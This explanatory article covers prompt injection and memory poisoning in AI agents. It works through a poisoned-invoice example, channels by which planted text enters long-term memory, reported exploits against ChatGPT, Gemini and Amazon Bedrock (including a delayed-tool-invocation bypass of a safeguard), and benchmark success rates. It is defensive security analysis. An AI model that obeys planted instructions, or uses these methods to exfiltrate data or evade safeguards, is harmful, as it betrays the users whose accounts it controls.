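# Prompt injection in AI agents: poisoned memory, misused tools and sub-agents

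## How can a document give orders to an AI agent?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that takes in text and produces more text. The attacker writes text that the model mistakes for an instruction from someone it should obey. In a simple chatbot, the damage is mostly limited to the answer, such as a slanted summary. An AI agent can do more harm because it runs a language model in a loop that reads inputs, chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are software functions for tasks such as reading a file, opening a web address or sending an email. If the agent mistakes an attacker's text for its user's instruction, it can act on that text through the user's accounts.

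Agents of this kind reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compared Muse to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's email, calendar or health information. OpenAI at first offered its rival product, Dots, only to people paying $100 a month, then extended it to $20 subscribers in December. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects.

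A chatbot can help a person draft a reply to a colleague. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) explained that an agent can in theory receive the colleague's message, work out an answer and send it without human involvement. The colleague's message then directly influences what the agent does, as can a message from anyone else who can reach the inbox.

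### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to file this month's supplier invoices, which have arrived as email attachments. The work runs roughly as follows.

1. The request enters the context window, which is the text the model has before it when it chooses its next step. The developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool are already there.
2. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies the details it needs. Here the call is a search of the inbox.
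3. An ordinary program around the model, often called the harness, runs the search and adds the result to the context window.
4. The model processes the longer window and chooses again. It opens an attachment, saves it to a folder, opens the next one, and continues until it writes a closing reply to the user.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents with memory, represents such a session as the sequence (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, r). The user's prompt is x, each a is an action, each o is the observation the environment returns, and r is the final response. The agent determines how many steps it takes.

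An outsider can get in through the observations. The user writes x, and the model produces the actions and the response, but the observations come from whatever text the tools can reach, some of which strangers wrote. In the attack that Yang and colleagues study, the attacker appends a text p to a single observation o, without changing the developer's instructions, the user's request or any later tool result.

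Now suppose one of the supplier invoices contains a line falsely stating that the user wants invoices copied to an outside address. (Yang and colleagues use a similar case, an email that misrepresents the user's preferences about outgoing invoices.) The line is the payload, the planted text that carries the attacker's instruction or false fact. When the agent opens the invoice, the payload enters the context window, where it can influence the model's next action. If the model treats the line as the user's real wish, its next tool call sends an email to the attacker. There is no obvious reason for the harness to block that email, since the user gave the agent permission to send email.

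### Instructions and data in one text

A language model receives its whole context window as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) gives this as the root of the problem, because the system's instructions and a stranger's web page end up "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (quoted in ArnoldIT, *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks*, 2025). According to Willison, models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by its origin.

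Developers mark where the user's turn and each tool result begin, and they train models to give the user's words more weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label. The model learns in training how much weight to give them, and no separate mechanism enforces it. How often this training fails to hold depends on the model and the attacker's skill.

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a careless program pastes them into its own command. Programmers learned to send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be fixed as completely as SQL injection, and advised organisations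 to concentrate on reducing the risk and impact of attacks.

A second channel would probably not solve the problem, because people use agents to act on what documents contain. An honest invoice tells its reader how much to pay and by when, and a user who asks an agent to deal with a landlord's email presumably wants it to do some of what the landlord asks. A malicious line also doesn't have to be phrased as a command. The malicious one in the invoice could falsely state that the user likes to have copies sent somewhere. A filter that removed every imperative sentence would miss that line and damage a lot of ordinary correspondence. The agent has to judge whose wish a sentence really expresses and whether that person has any say over the action.

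### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Reports of it date from 2022, when users found that they could make an application ignore its developer's instructions. They usually tried to divert the application from its task or make it reveal its hidden instructions, and the risk was mainly to the developer.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent treats them as orders from its user or developer. The attacker needs no access to the conversation, and the victim can be a user who made an ordinary request, such as asking for help with some invoices. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when companies were just beginning to connect chatbots to search engines and plugins. They pointed out that researchers had until then assumed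 the attacker was the person prompting the model.

The researchers described several ways a planted text could reach a model. An attacker can publish it on a page that a search is likely to retrieve, email it to someone whose assistant processes incoming mail, or trick users into pasting it into a chat themselves. The researchers demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat feature, which ran on GPT-4, as well as on code-completion engines and test applications of their own. Drawing on older computer security, they compared a model processing text retrieved from outside to a computer running a program that a stranger wrote.

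Those qualitative demonstrations showed that the attacks could work on products of the day, but they give little indication of how often an attack would succeed against a 2026 model. The paper's list of threats remains more relevant. It included a personal assistant that reads an email containing instructions, gathers private data and sends it out, with no human involved. Greshake and colleagues also noted that an injection could outlast a session if the system copied it into memory, and that an email assistant could spread an injection to other users like a computer worm. In early 2023 they presented the fully automated versions of these attacks largely as possibilities, because few products yet combined the necessary access with so little supervision.

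### The confused deputy

Security engineers had met the underlying problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers had also given the compiler permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

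One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills, which the user could not have done alone. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters", with authority from each and no way to keep the two apart. He did not blame the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until the compiler received its extra permission. He also did not think that better checks on file names would help, because a check for the billing file would miss other sensitive files, and a ban on the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. His remedy was the capability, a reference that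 both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the destination file, which the user could do only if they already had the right to write there.

The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler because it holds the user's authority over a mailbox and takes in text from a supplier who has no such authority. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post from a company that sells security software, argues that AI agents will rapidly multiply confused deputies and recommends Hardy's remedy.

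The comparison understates the difficulty in one respect. The compiler received the file name in a fixed place, and separate pieces of its code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so an engineer could at least see which of its two powers each piece should use. In an agent, any sentence in the context window may influence any tool call. A designer can restrict an agent's authority, but it is much harder to trace a particular email back to the person whose words caused the agent to send it.

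### What an attacker needs

Willison named the three requirements for data theft the "lethal trifecta". The agent reads untrusted content, can access private data, and can communicate with the outside world in a way that could send that data out. Security writers use the term "exfiltration" for sending private data to someone who should not have it.

The invoice agent meets all three conditions because of the job its user gave it. It has to open documents from suppliers and read the user's financial records, and a mail account that can receive messages can normally also send them. If any one of these conditions is missing, the theft described above usually fails. An agent that cannot send anything out may still treat the false line as genuine, but it cannot leak the invoices.

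The test covers only data theft. A planted instruction can also make an agent edit or delete files without any outside connection, or make an agent that only advises its user pass on a falsehood. An agent that meets all three conditions won't necessarily leak anything, since the model may detect the planted instruction or another part of the system may stop the email.

### How one mistake grows

So far the agent has copied one batch of invoices to a stranger. Memory, tools and delegation can each make the consequences larger.

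Long-term memory consists of notes, facts or procedures that an agent stores and uses again in later sessions. Agents need it because a context window has limited room and a new session typically starts with a fresh one. In the arrangement that Yang and colleagues test, the memory system processes the record of each session after it ends. Before the next session, it retrieves whatever seems relevant and places it ahead of the user's new request. If the agent stores the false line as a user preference, the preference will remain even when the supplier's invoice is no longer in the context window. In Yang and colleagues' version of the case, an agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may apply the instruction to every invoice that follows. Getting attacker-chosen content stored in an agent's long-term memory is called memory poisoning. It can happen through several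 channels, some of which don't require the agent to decide to save the text.

The harm an injected instruction can do depends on which tools the agent can use. An agent that can only move files between folders is of little use to an attacker. If the same model has access to email, a browser and a payment account, similar text could make it send out documents, change a supplier's bank details or buy something. Each account a user connects makes the agent more useful, but also adds to what a planted instruction can make it do.

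Delegation spreads the instruction to other agents. In larger systems, an agent called the orchestrator divides a task and hands the parts to sub-agents, which it creates or calls for that purpose. An orchestrator with several hundred invoices to file might create one sub-agent for each supplier. If it has already accepted the false preference, it may write that preference into every assignment, and the sub-agents will receive it from the agent they work for, with no sign that it came from an invoice. A sub-agent can also pass the error upwards if it reads the bad invoice and reports the supposed preference to the orchestrator as something it has learned about the user. Unless the designers have built in human confirmation, which makes the agent wait for a person to approve an action, a person may never see any of these exchanges.

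Consumer products already combine these features. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, describes Meta's agent as one that "knows you", works in the background and launches swarms of sub-agents. Sheasha, a Meta vice president, recalls that things did not always go as planned when staff first let it run unattended with their inboxes and calendars. Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection but still expects attackers to reach it sometimes through the data it reads. The company therefore hides real credentials from the agent and routes all its contact with the outside world through a separate system, Sentinel.

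Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or asks the user to approve it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's executives conceded that people who must approve every small action may start approving them by reflex. At launch, the company also opened a reward programme to outside researchers, which pays up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

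## How does text from a document get into an agent's long-term memory?

An agent's long-term memory is usually text in a file or database, and saving something there doesn't change the language model. The false line in the supplier's invoice gets into memory only if something copies or paraphrases it there. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the ways this can happen, based on two agents that anyone can download, OpenClaw and Hermes.

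### What an agent keeps

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as which folder the user keeps invoices in. Experience memory records what the agent did in earlier tasks and how those tasks turned out. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions for a kind of task, which developers often call skills. The invoice agent might have a skill that lists the steps for filing a month's invoices.

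The division adapts one from an earlier survey, *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which treats procedures as part of experiential memory. Dash and colleagues make procedures a separate type because they directly control what the agent does. Another survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), draws the same distinction, saying that "a memory records what happened, whereas a skill specifies how to act". An agent has to apply a false fact to a task before it does harm, but may carry out a false step in a skill as a matter of routine.

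Dash and colleagues describe the memory system as M = (S, W, R), where S is the store. The write function W turns the contents of the context window into an update of the store, and the retrieval function R takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. For an attack to work, W must run and pick up the attacker's text, and R must return it in a later session. Current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from. For example, if W stores the statement that the user wants invoices copied to an outside address, the entry can look the same whether the user or a supplier wrote it.

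Products differ a good deal in how they retrieve memories. Hermes copies its persistent memory into the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) at the start of every session, so the agent sees it without searching. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool.

The stores differ too. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, built an email assistant and gave it four kinds of memory in turn:

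- a tool that the model calls when it wants to save something
- a separate memory system, mem0, that manages the stored memories
- a searchable index, from which the assistant fetches passages that seem relevant
- a long context window that carries recent history forward

An index of old conversations, or a window that carries them forward, may hold the false line even if the model never selected it to be saved. Piet and colleagues also point out that users often have no way to see what such an index contains. In their set-up, a single email can be enough to plant an entry.

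### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues assume an attacker outside the system who can't open the memory store, edit the system prompt or send messages as the user, and who doesn't know which model the agent runs on. The attacker controls only content that the agent will come across in its work, such as a web page, an email or a file. Text from that content can reach memory through four channels, which differ in what triggers the write and in who or what decides what is written.

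The simplest channel is an explicit instruction. When a user says "remember my accountant's address", the agent calls its memory tool and saves the address. The instruction triggers the write and determines what the agent stores, with no further judgement by the model. The supplier would use this channel by wording the line in the invoice as a request to remember the copying rule. If the agent mistook the request for the user's, it would save the rule as given.

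Many agents also have a system prompt that tells them to save relevant or important information as they work, so that users don't have to ask each time. The model can then judge any incoming content against that instruction. The supplier's line no longer needs to include a request to save it, because how the user likes invoices handled is the kind of information an assistant should remember.

The third channel is compaction, in which a model replaces a long working history with a shorter summary. The harness triggers it when the context window is nearly full or the session ends, and a prompt written by the developer guides what the model keeps. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the OpenClaw harness can give the agent a turn before compaction, hidden from the user, to write lasting notes to a memory file so that the summary doesn't wipe out something important. With a window of 32,768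 tokens, this turn can begin at about 20,600 tokens, roughly 4,000 before compaction.

Suppose the invoice agent has ignored the false line so far and kept filing. After a few dozen attachments, the context window fills up and the model has to summarize what matters. The false line is now mixed in with file names, amounts and the user's real request. The summary may record it as the user's preference and leave out that it came only from an invoice.

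An agent can also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, called a skill. It may do this after a new sequence of steps succeeds, after it recovers from an error, or after the user corrects it. The agent itself judges that the steps are worth reusing. (If the user asks for the skill, Dash and colleagues count the write as an explicit instruction.) Suppose the agent obeyed the false line this month and sent the copies. Because nothing failed, it saves a skill for filing invoices that includes sending copies to the outside address. Next month it can follow the skill without reading the original line.

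Hermes creates skills this way and keeps revising them. It treats each step that ran without an error as sound and builds the next version around it, so the copying step becomes more entrenched each time it works. Deleting the bad invoice may not help. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted the records that an agent's skills came from and found that 80% of the attacks that had reached those skills persisted.

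### Nine weaknesses

Dash and colleagues trace these channels to nine weaknesses: two in the model, two in the prompts and five in the architecture of the surrounding system.

| Level | Weakness | Channels it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Instructions and data arrive as one sequence, so a sentence in a document can pass for a command to save something | Explicit instruction |
| Model | The model cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from when several share the window | Standing policy, compaction |
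| Prompt | The policy on what to save is vague | Standing policy |
| Prompt | The compaction prompt does not require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the store | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| System | The user's words, tool results and old memories share one context window | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
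| System | Long outside content can bring on compaction while the attacker's text is still in the window | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks a new skill before the agent saves it | Finished task to procedure |
| System | The agent improves a skill by building on its existing steps, including any planted ones | Finished task to procedure |

Dash and colleagues acknowledge that the missing check on skills is the same gap as the missing check on other entries, but they list it separately because a skill can do more damage.

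A developer who builds an agent on someone else's model can do little about the two model weaknesses, which Dash and colleagues describe as inherent limitations. The other seven weaknesses come from decisions about prompts and software. The developer can narrow the policy on what the agent saves, tell the summariser to leave out claims that appear only in outside documents, or hold new skills for review.

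An agent's policy on what to save seems to affect how often these attacks succeed. Dash and colleagues ran OpenClaw and Hermes on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and their attacks reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes, which saves information more freely. The difference presumably comes from how the two agents handle memory. Because the experiment used only one model, it can't show how much a stronger model would have lowered both figures. An agent with a narrower policy will also forget some things that its user would have liked it to keep.

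### Commands and plausible facts

Dash and colleagues call an attack on memory strong-signal if the planted text has features that a filter could find in the raw input, such as a direct command to remember something, a command that takes effect only after the user gives a certain reply, or a claim repeated so often that a summariser treats it as important. A weak-signal attack is much harder to spot because the text reads like ordinary content. It may be a false fact, an invented record of a successful task, or an extra step in an otherwise sensible procedure. The agent stores it because it looks useful.

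Dash and colleagues tested four existing filters against prompt injection. PromptArmor did best, catching 84% of the strong-signal attacks but only 43% of the weak-signal ones. PIGuard caught 52% and 18%. CommandSans and DataFilter also did much worse on weak signals, and each flagged around half of the harmless texts. After retraining on memory attacks, PIGuard caught 47% of the weak-signal attacks, but its detection of strong-signal attacks fell from 52% to 48% and its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%.

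The filters ran on small or fairly old models (PromptArmor on Llama 3.1, from 2024), so their absolute rates are a poor guide to what a filter built on a late-2026 model would catch. The gap between the two kinds of attack is probably more lasting, because there is evidence of it in newer models too.

That evidence comes from *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026), which studied the summaries agents write in the middle of a session. These summaries are not long-term memory, but a model has to make the same choice about what to keep and how to describe it. The researchers planted text in documents and had two OpenAI models from spring 2026 write the summaries. When a planted instruction's account number survived into the summary, the models marked it as suspicious in 219 of 220 cases. When the researchers planted a false account number as plain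 data, with no instruction attached, the models kept it and mostly did not mark it. In one case similar to the invoice, a notice that appeared to come from a landlord gave a false account number for the rent.

An instruction to an AI agent looks out of place in an invoice, since genuine suppliers have little reason to write one. An account number belongs there. Fei and colleagues turned this difference into a theorem about any system that has only the text to go on. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts an account number from a genuine record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a record the attacker wrote. Then

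p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An attacker who writes exactly as genuine suppliers do reduces the distance to 0, and the system must then accept forged numbers as often as real ones. A better model can get closer to the limit but can't pass it. Fei and colleagues proved the theorem for programs that decide which actions an agent may take, and note that it also covers memories the harness presents as the user's words.

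Forgeries are rarely that good. A forged invoice may name a bank in an unexpected country or contradict last month's details, and a capable model can notice this. A system can also use information from outside the text, especially provenance, a record of where a piece of text or a memory came from. Provenance would largely solve the case of the copying rule, because a supplier has no say over the user's preferences and the system could refuse to store a preference that it found only in a supplier's attachment. It helps less with the supplier's bank details, because the supplier is the proper source for those. The system would also need to confirm that the invoice came from the supplier.

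The boundary between strong and weak signals is blurry. Dash and colleagues count phrases about what the user prefers as signs of an explicit command, but one of their examples of a weak signal is a false statement about what the user requires. The line in the invoice could be a strong or a weak signal, depending on its wording.

### ChatGPT, 2024

Researchers have publicly demonstrated memory poisoning on several commercial products. These demonstrations show that an attack was possible on the version tested, but they don't measure how often it would have worked.

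Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs at Embrace The Red, tested ChatGPT soon after OpenAI gave it a memory. In *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* (2024), he described three ways for a stranger's text to reach the memory tool. Text in a Google document or an image that the user had added to the chat could make ChatGPT save false memories. Rehberger managed to add dozens of entries at once, and found that planted text could also delete everything ChatGPT had stored. The third way, through a web page, was less reliable. ChatGPT at first refused to use its memory tool after reading one, and Rehberger got around this only some of the time. He suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a safeguard for browsing but not for documents or images.

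ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice whenever it saved something, and users could click on it to see the new entry. An attentive user could catch the attack this way, but only after the entry had been saved. Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2024. The company closed the report, treating it as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed because a stranger could alter data in a user's profile that would affect all later conversations.

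In June he sent OpenAI a more serious version, which he made public in September as *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the stored memory was an instruction that made ChatGPT's Mac app send the user's messages and its own replies to an outside server. Since the app loaded the memory into each new chat, the leak continued in conversations unrelated to the original web page. The data leaked through a known weakness in how the app displayed images from other servers. OpenAI had partly fixed that weakness on its website in December 2023 with a check that ran in the web version itself, but the Mac app shipped without the check.

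In version 1.2024.247 of the Mac app, released in September 2024, OpenAI closed the route by which the data left. But as Rehberger pointed out, a website or document could still write to memory, so an attacker could keep planting false facts or wait for another way to get data out.

Tenable, a security company, later found another way to do both. By then ChatGPT was reading web pages through a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* explained that planted text could get SearchGPT to include instructions in its output to ChatGPT. The separation failed because ChatGPT, which did have access to the memories, acted on that output. Tenable first contacted OpenAI in December 2024 and wrote in its advisory that no solution was yet in place.

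### Gemini, 2025

As a safeguard against this kind of attack, Google's assistant Gemini generally did not use sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while processing untrusted content. In February 2025, Rehberger described a way around this safeguard in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

Rehberger asked Gemini to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. These made Gemini end the summary with a question and leave a condition in the conversation: if the user replied in a certain ordinary way, Gemini should save some false details. Gemini saved nothing until Rehberger replied, and then treated the save as his own request. In a new chat, it repeated a false age from the document.

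The safeguard worked while Gemini was reading the document, but it failed one turn later, when the document's text was still in the context window and the latest message came from the user. The user had agreed only to hear more about the document's subject. Dash and colleagues list this attack pattern as a conditional command. Rehberger suggested requiring the user's explicit confirmation for every sensitive tool call once untrusted text has entered a conversation.

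Google received Rehberger's report in December 2024 and rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. That assessment has some merit, because the user had to open a stranger's document and then keep talking, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved information when it stored the memory. Rehberger compared the attack to phishing, but he didn't expect it to be hard to get a user to continue a conversation, and he argued that the effect on any one victim could be significant. Google left open the possibility that its product team would fix the problem anyway.

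The false memories in this demonstration were harmless, but Microsoft reported in February 2026 that some companies manipulate assistants' memories for profit.

### Amazon Bedrock Agents, 2025

In both ChatGPT and Gemini, the model called a memory tool during the conversation. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead attacked an agent through compaction. The agent was built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. If a developer switches on memory, Bedrock has a model summarise each session when it ends and keeps the summary for up to 365 days. In later sessions, Bedrock places the summaries in the agent's system instructions, which the model tends to prioritise over ordinary text.

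Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) describes a simple travel assistant that could read websites and book or cancel trips. It used Amazon's default prompts and Nova Premier model. An attacker sent a user a link to what looked like a guide to national parks, and the user gave the link to the assistant. The page contained instructions, hidden from human visitors, for the model that would later summarise the session. Because the instructions had nothing to do with the user's question, the assistant's reply looked normal. When the session ended, the summarising model included them in its summary under an invented topic, and Amazon Bedrock stored the result. Several days later, the user came back to book a flight. The assistant made the booking as usual but also sent the details to the attacker's server, using its tool for reading web pages.

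The default summarising prompt is an example of compaction that does not filter text by source. It instructed the model to include the user's goals and the assistant's actions, and not to leave out any detail of the conversation, which included the text of the web page. The demonstration also had no equivalent of ChatGPT's "Memory updated" notice, so the user had no sign in either session that anything was wrong.

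Unit 42 described the attack as an instance of the general, unsolved problem of prompt injection, "not a vulnerability in the Amazon Bedrock platform." It had deliberately left off Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter, to represent an agent with minimal protection. Amazon saw the research before publication and replied that developers could easily reduce the risk by turning on Guardrails with its policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agreed that this specific attack could be stopped by Guardrails and another built-in check, which screens the user's input before the agent acts on it, but did not report testing either one. Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, sells a competing filter that the post recommends alongside Amazon's.

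## How often does a poisoned memory change what the agent does later?

The demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon Bedrock showed that a stranger's text can reach an assistant's memory and influence later conversations, but not how often this would happen. Measuring that requires running many attempts and following each one into a later session, because a false memory has no effect until the agent uses it. Five groups published such measurements in 2026. The overall attack success rates they reported range from zero to just over 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they tested.

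### Three stages

For the false line in the supplier's invoice to cause a leak next month, the memory system must first store the line or something with the same meaning. When the user hands over the next batch of invoices, the system must retrieve that entry and place it in the context window. The model must then act on the entry by sending the copies, rather than ignoring it or asking the user about it.

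The chance that all of this happens is a product of three rates:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each rate counts only the attempts that passed the previous stage. If half the attempts pass each stage, one in eight succeeds overall. An agent that reliably blocks any one stage is safe from the attack, even if the other two rates are 100%.

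A rate for a single stage can therefore make an attack sound more dangerous than it is. But the formula covers only one later request. The false line stays in the store, so it could affect how the agent handles every new batch of invoices.

### Seven hundred documents and six models

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three rates separately. They built 700 pairs, each with an otherwise harmless document and a false memory that an attacker wants to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, patents and computer code. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details and would affect what an assistant says. In the other 200, it concerned what an agent does with its tools.

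The researchers tested six models, all released by May 2026, with two memory designs. In the first, the model itself calls a tool to save a memory. In the second, a separate model called an external manager decides what to save after the assistant has replied. The manager receives only the user's request and the reply, never the document, so the attacker's text can be saved only if it appears in the reply and the manager then chooses to save it.

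GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false preferences and personal details with its own memory tool, but the external manager saved only 75% of them from GPT-5.5's replies. For false memories about agent actions, the rates were 91.5% and 46.5%. When Pulipaka and colleagues replayed the same conversations through five small models acting as managers, the write rate ranged from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They used Flash-Lite for their main results, so another manager would probably have produced lower figures.

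Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to attack. Using its own tool, it saved 64% of the false preferences and personal details but only 6.5% of the false memories about agent actions. In 61% of the agent-action cases where it saved nothing, it openly refused the planted request or identified the text as untrusted. When GPT-5.5 saved nothing, it nearly always answered the user's question without warning them that the document was hostile, even though its reasoning sometimes showed that it had recognised the attack.

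To measure the later stages, the researchers placed false memories alongside harmless ones and started a new session without the original document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory. For the agent tasks, they used a simulated environment built with OpenClaw. A small model chose which memories to retrieve.

The table gives the results for agent actions with an external manager and related requests. The last column multiplies the three rates.

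| Model | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Action rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 95% | 89% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65% | 95% | 82% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% |

Multiplying the rates gives 0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60 = 0.031, or about 3%, for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.825 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.627, or about 63%, for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These products are close to the end-to-end range of 3% to 66% that Pulipaka and colleagues report for related agent tasks, but this is only a rough check. For false preferences and personal details, they report 41% to 74%, whereas the same calculation with the external-manager rates gives only about 9% for Sonnet 4.6. The write rates from the tool-based design would fit the 41% to 74% range better.

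The models differ mostly at the first stage, where the write rate varies by a factor of 15. The retrieval rate hardly varies. The action rates are all at least 60%, and since each is based on about 100 cases, gaps of a few points between models mean little. Sonnet 4.6 rarely accepts an instruction about its tools from a stranger's document, but it acts on such an instruction more than half the time once it appears among its memories. The researchers supplied most of the memories in that test because Sonnet 4.6 had stored only 15 of the agent-action memories on its own, too few to study what happened next.

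Some kinds of false memory were also harder to plant. The external manager saved 35% of the memories meant to sabotage GPT-5.5's work but only 8% of those meant to leak private data, averaged over a strong attack and a weak one. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more sensitive to openly harmful requests than to statements that resemble ordinary preferences.

### Related and unrelated requests

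A false memory had much less effect when the user made an unrelated request. For agent tasks, the retrieval rate fell from at least 94% to between 13% and 18%, and the action rate fell from at least 60% to between 6% and 17%. The product of DeepSeek V4-Pro's three rates fell from 63% to about 1% (0.825 × 0.15 × 0.11). For false preferences and personal details, the action rate on unrelated requests was between 0% and 6%.

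This protects a user less than you might expect from the numbers. The false rule about copying invoices probably wouldn't affect a restaurant booking, but it would come up when the agent handles invoices, which is when it can do damage.

How the system retrieves its memories also matters a lot. The low retrieval rates for unrelated requests came from a model that had to pick out only the useful entries. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a similarity search, which converts texts into lists of numbers and returns the entries closest to the user's request. It returned the top 5 or top 15 entries from a store of 40 to 60. Even for unrelated requests, these included the false agent-action memory in 98% to 99% of cases. The search always returns a fixed number of entries, however poor the match, and a memory about how to carry out tasks resembles almost any request made to an agent.

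If the other two rates stayed the same, this kind of search would raise DeepSeek V4-Pro's figure for unrelated requests from about 1% to 9%. Putting every memory in the context window would have the same effect, because the retrieval rate would be 100%.

### Memory that loads itself

The retrieval stage also helps explain the difference between the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested. Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attacks across seven kinds of task, such as handling files, browsing the web and managing a calendar. They checked whether the false content had reached memory, and they also opened a new session with a related request to see whether that content had any effect.

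OpenClaw had a write rate of 34% and later acted on 17% of what it had stored. Hermes had a write rate of 67% and acted on 65%. Multiplying the two rates gives about 6% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The calculation has only two factors because the second rate covers both retrieval and action.

Because Hermes loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, a false entry is already there when the user makes a request. OpenClaw may not search its memory, or may search without finding the entry. If OpenClaw acted on 65% of the false entries it retrieved, as Hermes does, its overall rate of 17% would mean that it retrieved the entry about 26% of the time. The actual retrieval rate is unknown, and text in the system prompt may also influence the model more than text returned by a search.

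Automatic loading is useful and risky because it keeps all of an agent's memories in view, including any poisoned ones. The agent won't forget the user's accountant just because it failed to search for the name. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents are easier to poison when they write and retrieve memories more freely to do better on long tasks.

The benchmark also shows a trade-off for the attacker between getting text into memory and getting the agent to act on it. On Hermes, plausible false facts reached memory in 65% of attempts, compared with 43% for explicit commands to remember something. But Hermes acted on 42% of the stored facts, compared with 86% of the stored commands. The false facts are also harder for a filter to catch because they look like ordinary content.

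The tests of both agents are a fairly weak guide to live use for email, Slack and web tasks, because Dash and colleagues supplied the attacker's text in a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. An agent that fetches an email through a live tool may get no such warning, so the figures for those tasks could be too low.

### Sixty sessions later

MemoryDojo studies how long a false memory stays influential, which a single follow-up request can't show. Yang and colleagues assembled 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for it, each with up to 60 sessions. In most runs, the attacker's text appeared once, in a tool result during the first session. The agent then did ordinary tasks and updated its memory after each one.

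The researchers repeated this with five memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes about past sessions, Mem0 extracts facts from those sessions, and Graphiti records people, things and the relations between them. Memora links extracted facts to records of the sessions they came from. Letta has several layers of memory, including a core section that it supplies in every session. The main tests used the model GPT-5.6-Luna.

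When all the tasks in a sequence belonged to one domain, a plain payload made the agent do what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. With payloads revised for each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

The plain payload failed at different stages in different systems. Mem0 stored at least part of it in 61% of runs, while the other four systems did so in at least 98%. Mem0's fact extraction seems to have left it out of many records. Graphiti stored it in 98% of runs but retrieved it for only 33% of later tasks. In one banking run, Graphiti's record of the session contained the whole payload, but its search returned extracted facts about relations, none of which included the attacker's instruction. When a system retrieved the payload, the agent acted on it only about a quarter of the time, or less with Mem0.

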